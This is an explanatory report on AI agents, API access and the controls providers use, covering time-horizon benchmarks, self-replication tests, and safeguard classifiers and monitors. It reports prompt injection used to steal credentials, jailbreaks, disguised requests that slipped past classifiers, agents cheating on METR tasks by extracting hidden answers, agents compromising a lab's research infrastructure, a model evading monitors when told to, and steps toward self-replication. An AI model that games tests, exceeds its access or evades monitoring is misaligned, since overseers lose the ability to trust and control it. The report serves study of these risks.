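# Agentic AI development capabilities and the regulation of API and agent-framework access

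## What are an AI agent, an API and an agent framework?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works through a task in many steps. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. People use agents to write and test software, run office work and operate websites. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. A few companies can therefore decide who runs a capable agent and for what purpose, and both they and governments began to use that power in 2025 and 2026.

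Researchers and lawmakers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, does not choose among the existing definitions. Its inclusion criteria require, among other things, that a system can reliably make at least three tool calls without help and can make changes on a computer as well as describe them. The EU's AI Act does not use "agent" as a legal category (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, gives the most practical description because it names the parts. The agency's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools.

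The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until they turn inputs into useful outputs. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. Inference with a language model produces text, which by itself changes nothing in the world. The agent framework, also called a harness or scaffold, is the software around the model that runs it in a loop, supplies tools and memory, and can start further agents. An API lets a customer's program send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A developer platform combines API access with tools, storage and places to run agents.

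### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, on a laptop and types "fix this bug and publish the update". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes what happens next.

Codex CLI is the framework, an ordinary program on the laptop that does not contain the model. It first assembles a request containing the programmer's sentence, standing instructions for the model, the name of the current folder, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a list of tools. One tool runs shell commands, the typed commands programmers use to operate a computer. Another searches the web. The programmer may have added more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

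The framework sends this request over the internet to OpenAI's API, along with a credential. A credential is any secret, such as a password, key or login token, that proves to a computer who is making a request. The laptop stores this credential, and OpenAI's server uses it to find the account.

The provider's server then arranges the pieces into a prompt and adds its own system message, which takes priority over everything the customer has written. It splits the text into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model works on, and runs inference. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the laptop receives only the model's output.

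That output is either a finished message to the programmer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the first tool call might name the shell tool and give the command to open a file. A tool call is only text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

The framework, running on the laptop, reads the tool call, opens the file and adds its contents to the record of the task. It then sends the whole record back to the API, because Codex does not rely on OpenAI's server to keep the conversation between calls. The next reply may contain a change to the file, and the one after that a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the framework includes the error message in its next request, and the model replies with another edit. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls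 before it answers the user, which could exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Once the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

Publishing the update requires a different credential. The model's reply contains a command that uploads the corrected code to a code host such as GitHub. The laptop runs the command, and the code host checks the programmer's own access token, which is also stored on the laptop. OpenAI did not issue that token and does not need to see it, but if a command printed it on the screen, the laptop would send it to the API with the rest of the record. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the programmer reads that the job is finished.

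Commands from Codex's shell tool run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that the programmer has added through MCP, which have to enforce their own limits. Some tools run on the provider's computers even when the framework runs on a laptop. Anthropic executes web searches and some code on its own servers, so one request can set off several searches before the customer receives a reply. For most of the tool traffic that Anthropic handles, however, the customer's machine does the work.

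### When the provider runs the framework

The programmer could instead give the task to a hosted framework, which runs on the provider's computers, so the agent can keep working when the programmer's laptop is closed. Anthropic sells one called Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, customers define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and the company runs the agent.

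Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the service's three parts. A harness calls the model and passes on the model's tool calls. A sandbox runs the code. A session log, kept outside both, records every event so a new harness can pick up the work if the old one crashes.

Concern about stolen credentials shaped much of this design. In an earlier version, Anthropic kept everything in one container, including the customer's credentials and the code the model had written. That left the service open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain the credentials, and could then use them to start new sessions without the original limits.

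Anthropic now keeps tokens away from where generated code runs. For a code repository, the service uses the access token while setting up the sandbox and builds it into the connection, so the agent can upload code without handling the token. For other outside services, a vault holds the tokens, and a separate program fetches one when a tool call needs it.

In the laptop version, OpenAI supplied inference and perhaps a web search. In the hosted version, one company runs the loop, executes the code, keeps the log and manages the credentials for the customer's repository. That company can see much more of the work and can interrupt it at more points. Customers can also mix the two arrangements by connecting Anthropic's harness to machines in their own private cloud.

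### Three routes to the same model

So far the programmer has dealt directly with the company that made the model. Many users reach the model another way, and how they reach it affects which company has the customer's name and which company can read the requests.

Cloud companies resell models alongside the servers they rent out. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models through two services that look alike to a buyer. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock, its marketplace for models, where it processes the customer's data and does not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic operates the other service, Claude Platform on AWS, and processes the data there, while AWS handles the login and the bill. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains how the services' features also differ. For anyone who wants to inspect requests for misuse, the operator matters more than the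 features, because AWS is the company in a position to read requests sent through Bedrock.

These arrangements can change quickly. Until April 2026, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft required developers to access most OpenAI services through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. One day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced a revised deal, Amazon and OpenAI put OpenAI models on Bedrock in preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). OpenAI has since made its models and Codex generally available on AWS.

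The remaining route is through another company's product. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing departments, lets its customers build agents with its Breeze product. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze picks the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. A sales manager who sets up a Breeze agent is a customer of HubSpot, which is in turn a customer of OpenAI.

EU law has names for these positions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the model provider, the system provider who builds the agent, and the deployer who uses it, and argues that agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. With Breeze, for example, HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

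### Where access can be controlled

The bug fix depended on a chain of suppliers, most of whom the programmer never thought about. Each of them could in principle refuse service. The table lists the suppliers in order, from the hardware to the place where the agent's action takes effect.

| Layer | What it contributes | Firms, for example | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and inference | Nvidia, Google | Buying the hardware |
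| Cloud computing | Rented servers and storage | AWS, Microsoft, Google | Renting the hardware |
| Weights | The trained model | Closed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google. Open: Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Obtaining a copy of the model |
| API and developer platform | Inference on request, hosted tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; AWS as reseller | Sending requests to the model |
| Framework | The loop, tools and memory | OpenAI (Codex CLI), Anthropic (Claude Code), Google (Gemini CLI) | Particular actions, such as a shell command |
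| Application | A finished product with an agent inside | HubSpot, Salesforce, Perplexity | Using the agent in that product |
| Service acted on | The site or account that the agent changes | GitHub, Amazon's shop | The upload or the purchase itself |

Some firms operate at several layers of the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out servers, trains models, sells API access and publishes a framework, while HubSpot builds on other companies' models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied depend on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. This dependence makes the API a control point, a place in the supply chain where a rule on a few parties changes what many others can do.

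The API holds this position only while the weights stay private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven degrees of access to a model, from most closed to most open. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second allows access only through a particular app, the third offers an API, and the fourth also lets customers train the model further through the API. At the fifth, the developer publishes the weights for download, which makes the model open-weight. At the last two, it also releases the training data and code, with or without limits on their use.

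Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking a provider. They can also keep using the same agent framework. Codex CLI, for example, lets users send requests to any server that accepts the same format, including one in their own office.

A website at the far end of the chain can control agents' access only if it can tell them from people, which it often cannot. Staufer and colleagues report that only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a site could check, and that six present themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from.

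Amazon has threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just as a human assistant would, and so is not bound by the files in which websites set out rules for automated visitors.

### Admission and use

Access gating means deciding, at the API and on developer platforms, who may use a model and for what. These are separate decisions. Admission covers whether a person can open an account, from which country and after what checks, while use covers what that person may do once admitted.

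The programmer met both an admission check and a limit on use. OpenAI's server controlled admission by checking a credential before it ran any inference. The note on which folders the agent could write to was a limit on use. A model's reply can also limit use. For example, a paying customer with a valid key for Anthropic's API may still get a response that ends with the stop reason "refusal". Code hosts combine the two controls in a single token, which can let its holder read a repository but not change it. Security engineers have long treated admission and limits on use as separate questions, and a NIST concept paper on agent identity (2026) lists identification and authorization as separate items.

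To decide whom to admit, a provider needs facts about the person or company, ideally before the work starts. To limit use, it needs to see the requests or actions while the work is going on, and later sections discuss how well it can interpret them. One company does not always have both kinds of information. In the Breeze case, HubSpot knows who its customers are, but the inference requests go to OpenAI, whose customer is HubSpot.

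How well a limit works also depends on whose computer enforces it. Command-line agents commonly ask the user to confirm before they edit a file or run a command, and several browser agents ask only before logins and payments. These checks protect users from the agent's mistakes, but they are a weak barrier against a user who wants to do harm, at least where the framework runs on that user's own computer. Seven of the 30 agents in the index, including Codex, have a framework with public source code, and a competent programmer can remove the confirmation step.

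## What makes an AI system able to develop and deploy software on its own?

In the bug-fix example, the programmer typed one sentence and later read that the job was finished. How much of such a job an agent can do without help depends on the model, the framework that runs it, and what people let it access. "Autonomous" can refer to at least three activities here, and an agent may succeed at one but fail at another.

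Autonomous software development means turning a request into working, tested code. Autonomous AI research means choosing experiments, running them and drawing conclusions that improve AI models. This research involves a lot of software development, but the hard part is often deciding what to try. Autonomous deployment means putting a program into operation, which takes a server, money to pay for it and permission to use it. At the extreme, an agent obtains all three on its own and starts another copy of itself.

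### From a plan to a running program

An agent working on a long task needs a plan it can revise when it learns something new. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, a mistake that can lead an agent to write excellent code for the wrong program. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

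By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Tests help because they let an agent check its code without waiting for a person. A computer can often run a test suite in minutes, whereas a research team may wait months to learn whether it chose a good direction.

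A failed test also prompts the model to make a repair, as it did in the bug fix, but the model can repair only problems that appear in the record. If a fix breaks a feature that no test covers, every test passes and the agent publishes the broken software.

The model's weights don't change during the task, so any information it needs from earlier in the task has to be in the text the framework sends or in files the agent can open. OpenAI reported that two API settings improved GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long records.

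An agent can also start other agents and give each one part of the job. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The figure counts hours of running time, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the agents finished.

Putting a program into operation also requires resources that people and companies control. Publishing requires a credential, a server requires an account and a way to pay, and training a model requires scarce chips. Suppliers can withdraw these resources without making the model less capable. For example, on July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran isolated training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing use fell sharply for reinforcement learning, in which a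 model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake makes the task fail. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
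| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate at each step to a tenth lets it attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Since a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, small differences in reliability could determine whether it is useful.

The formula underestimates the chance of finishing, because agents repair many of their mistakes. Let *r* be the share of mistakes that the agent catches and fixes in time. The chance of a lasting mistake at each step is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of finishing becomes [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes in ten leaves one lasting mistake per thousand steps. It finishes the 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. In this simple model, tests that let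 the agent catch and fix nine mistakes in ten help as much as a tenfold cut in its error rate.

Starting over can also help, but less than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts with a 37% chance each would produce at least one success about 90% of the time, although someone would still have to identify the attempt that worked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated attempts would have helped only with the rest.

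Some mistakes also can't be undone. An agent can correct a line of code in its next edit, but it can't recall a payment or a faulty package that users have already installed. An agent reliable enough to write software may therefore still need a person's approval to release it.

### Time horizons

METR measures tasks by human working time rather than by number of steps, which can vary between agents doing the same job. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

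To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, though for some tasks it relies on experts' guesses. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

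A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same models had an 80% horizon of only about an hour and a half. METR judged that the companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%.

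Comparing the two horizons gives a check on the arithmetic above. If agents failed at a constant rate for each hour of a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For the models Metavert lists, it is between a quarter and a tenth. So agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would predict. That fits the GPT-5 result, where success depended heavily on which task the agent got.

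METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The set has few long tasks, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or longer. A 99% horizon would matter more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but METR (2026) calculates that measuring one would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of task lengths.

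Cheating makes time-horizon estimates more uncertain. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same framework. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such runs, which are failures for a customer who wants working software.

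Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's method for its unrealistic tasks and its small, biased sample. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used for their November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains on automatically checkable tasks remain exponential, after the earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but that models are weaker where the work takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models are still improving at this task, with the newest reaching "borderline above the bar" while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

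Tests on ordinary work have produced similar results. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. In November 2026, a long time horizon was good evidence that an agent could build software to a clear specification, but much weaker evidence that it could decide what to build.

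### How much AI research do agents do?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, where agents work on real tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Its follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would have needed. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79%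 of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

These are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

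The work also takes a large budget. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). An outsider with the same model but a small budget could not work this way.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if Claude overrates its own work. It also isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

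Agents can lead a quarter of the work and still have only a modest effect on the whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It also reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI. When agents speed up coding, the slower parts of research, such as review and waiting for computing time, limit the overall pace.

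Outsiders have been able to examine this only in part. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to EconoTimes, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal benchmarks had sped up 1.9 times, but it remained unsure how much of the speedup was due to AI. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

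Experiments can separate the model's contribution from other changes inside a company. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each using a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But a person worked with the model throughout, so the pilot measured assistance rather than autonomous work.

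*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model can choose experiments well by itself. The model under test acted as the Researcher, which proposes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. A second agent, the Coder, wrote the code and always ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each run had one H100, a high-end AI chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks with the same Coder and budget, and the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks was the baseline.

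The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary.

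Progress is slower by another of their measures. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing was used, has doubled every 14.6 months and is not accelerating. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

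Every TasteVal task comes with a quick, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also gave the models the problems to solve, and choosing a problem is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated rate for another human researcher is 77%.

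By late 2026, agents could run much of a research project once someone had defined the question and a way to score the answers, but choosing the question was still mostly human work.

### What the framework adds

A laboratory's model may perform differently for a customer, because the customer can build a different framework around it. Two sets of experiments show how much changing the framework alone affects performance.

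In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own framework while the model's weights stayed fixed. The agent began with little more than a command line and a simple editing tool. Over many rounds it gained better ways to view and edit files, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public code repositories, rose from 20% to 50%.

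The gains in TasteVal were smaller. Jaffe and Sherburn normally ran their Researcher in ReAct, a simple framework in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. They then changed it so that, while an experiment ran, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This made Opus 5.0 1.38 times as efficient with experimental computing, equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress in models, and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may have had no effect.

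Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 when it proposed experiments for a separate Coder, and 0.80 when a single agent did both jobs. The difference is well within the noise, but the single agent cost about half as much to run. Separating the jobs did make the experiment easier to interpret. A minor change to how the framework reused earlier text had a larger practical effect. In early trials, it cut the Researcher's API bill to about a fifth with no change in performance.

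The two studies most likely differ because they had different starting points. Zhang and colleagues improved a bare framework around a model from 2024, while Jaffe and Sherburn adjusted one that already worked. A good framework seems to matter most when the existing one lacks something basic, so a safety test in a poor framework can understate what customers will get out of the same model. Anyone can now start from a good framework, since the code of Codex and several others is public, so restricting frameworks alone would withhold little from a capable programmer who has a model.

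### Servers, money and copies

Most deployment by agents is routine and uses access that someone has granted. The bug-fix agent published its update with the programmer's token, and a company can let an agent start servers on the company's account. Self-deployment is harder because nobody has granted the agent access. The agent has to obtain computers and money, get a working copy of itself running on those computers, and keep the copy running when people try to shut it down.

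The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broke this problem into parts in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company's systems, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The researchers tested five models on these parts separately and never let one attempt the whole sequence in the real world.

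Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when tested on the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies a customer's identity, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

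Counting the best of ten attempts is a sensible way to look for a capability, but it overstates how well an agent would do if it had to act in secret. A failed identity check or a clumsy theft can alert the people the agent is trying to avoid, so it may not get a second attempt.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that the best models of 2025 had a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still judged success under real-world conditions unlikely. Time horizons have grown several times over since the middle of 2025, so neither result reliably shows what the models of December 2026 can do.

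An AI system can copy itself much more easily when it already has access to its model's weights. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and found that 11 could create a running copy of themselves. Some used models small enough to run on a personal computer. The experiment did not require the agent to break into a company or pass an identity check.

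An agent built on a closed model such as Claude or GPT could copy its framework and a credential to a rented server and have a second agent working within minutes. Both agents would still send every request to the provider's API and would stop if the provider revoked the credential. To keep running without the provider, the copy would need stolen weights and enough chips to run them, or have to switch to an open-weight model, which may be less capable.

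## What can a provider see and stop at the API?

Before a provider can cut off an agent by revoking its credential, it has to detect a reason to. Some checks run before the model responds, others run while it is responding, and some happen days later, when an investigator reads the logs, and the fastest checks generally have the least evidence to work with.

| Check | What it can detect | How quickly it acts |
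|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and location | A banned customer, or a request from a country the provider doesn't serve | Before inference |
| Rate limit | Unusually heavy use by one account | As soon as the account passes the limit |
| The model's own training | A request the model recognizes as harmful | In the reply |
| Safeguard classifier | Prohibited content in a prompt or reply | During the reply |
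| Agent monitoring | An agent going beyond its instructions | During the task, sometimes after the harmful action |
| Review of logs and linked accounts | A pattern spread over many requests | Often days or weeks |
| Suspension | Nothing by itself; it acts on what other checks find | From the next request |

### Before the model runs

OpenAI can see which account sent a request, may know who pays the bill, and can estimate the sender's location from the IP address. For advanced cybersecurity work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company is taking extra steps to restrict access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

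None of these facts establishes who is using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a hacking campaign against European political organizations ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. In another, criminals took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. To the provider, this activity appeared to come from the key's legitimate owner. Identity checks at sign-up have a similar weakness. One group in the report had an automated system for opening verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces.

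A rate limit caps the number of requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. Its main purpose is to share out computing capacity, but it also slows attackers. A sudden jump in use may reveal a stolen key, but heavy use isn't suspicious by itself, because ordinary coding agents also use the API heavily.

Proposals for customer checks in cloud computing were mostly designed for companies that rent servers to train models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these companies are usually large, identifiable and committed to a long job. API providers instead receive huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs.

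The account holder may also be a business with thousands of users of its own. OpenAI lets such customers attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without blocking everyone else. A provider without this information may have to choose between tolerating a bad user and blocking the whole application.

### While the model is answering

If the request passes these checks, the model itself may refuse it. OpenAI tests this with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

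Some harmful requests still get through, so providers add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or replies. Checking everything with a classifier as capable as the main model could double the cost of running the service. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have therefore all adopted a cascade, in which a cheap classifier examines all the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

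The cheapest classifier is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned from examples, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

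Their own system guards Anthropic's Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the prompt and reply together, and the system combines the two scores. It reads them together because attackers had got past an earlier version by disguising requests so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

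OpenAI's classifiers can pause a reply while the model is still writing it if the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming. The system then runs a second check and either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to recognize than requests about weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble requests from people defending their systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding. The paper's best arrangement uses the probe's result in clear cases and sends the uncertain 8% or so to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The paper's methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

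With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring customers' agents for misalignment, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting files without permission. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told the model to try.

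### False alarms among ten million sessions

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged session is malicious is

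95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

If the provider blocked every flagged session, it would block about 105 innocent sessions for each malicious one. Investigating all the flagged sessions first would take about 5,000 hours, at half an hour each.

A hypothetical second stage examines only the flagged sessions, keeping 90% of the malicious ones flagged and clearing 99% of the innocent ones.

| | Malicious sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Chance that an alarm is true |
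|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

People could investigate the remaining sessions in about 93 hours, but the provider would now miss about 14 malicious sessions instead of five. The second stage can't recover the five that the first stage missed because, as *Exstill* (2026) notes, the stronger classifier in a cascade receives only what the weaker one flags. Designers can therefore set the first stage to flag far more than the provider would want to block.

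Anthropic's figures follow this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on a month of real Claude traffic from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Per 10 million requests, that is about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals, some of them presumably justified.

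The arithmetic also assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. If both stages flagged the same innocent sessions, the second would clear almost none of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better. A reviewer with more information than the first classifier should help even more, and an agent's long record can supply that information.

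In the illustrative example, the odds that a session is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. If the agent does something twice as common in attacks as in ordinary work, such as scanning a network for open services, the odds double to 1 to 50,000, which is still too low to justify acting. But 20 independent signs of that strength would multiply the starting odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, bringing them to about 10 to 1.

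The main weakness of the argument is that real signs are not independent. For example, companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report security flaws. A tester's session might resemble a crime at all 20 steps, and the record may not show that the owner gave permission, which is what separates the test from a crime.

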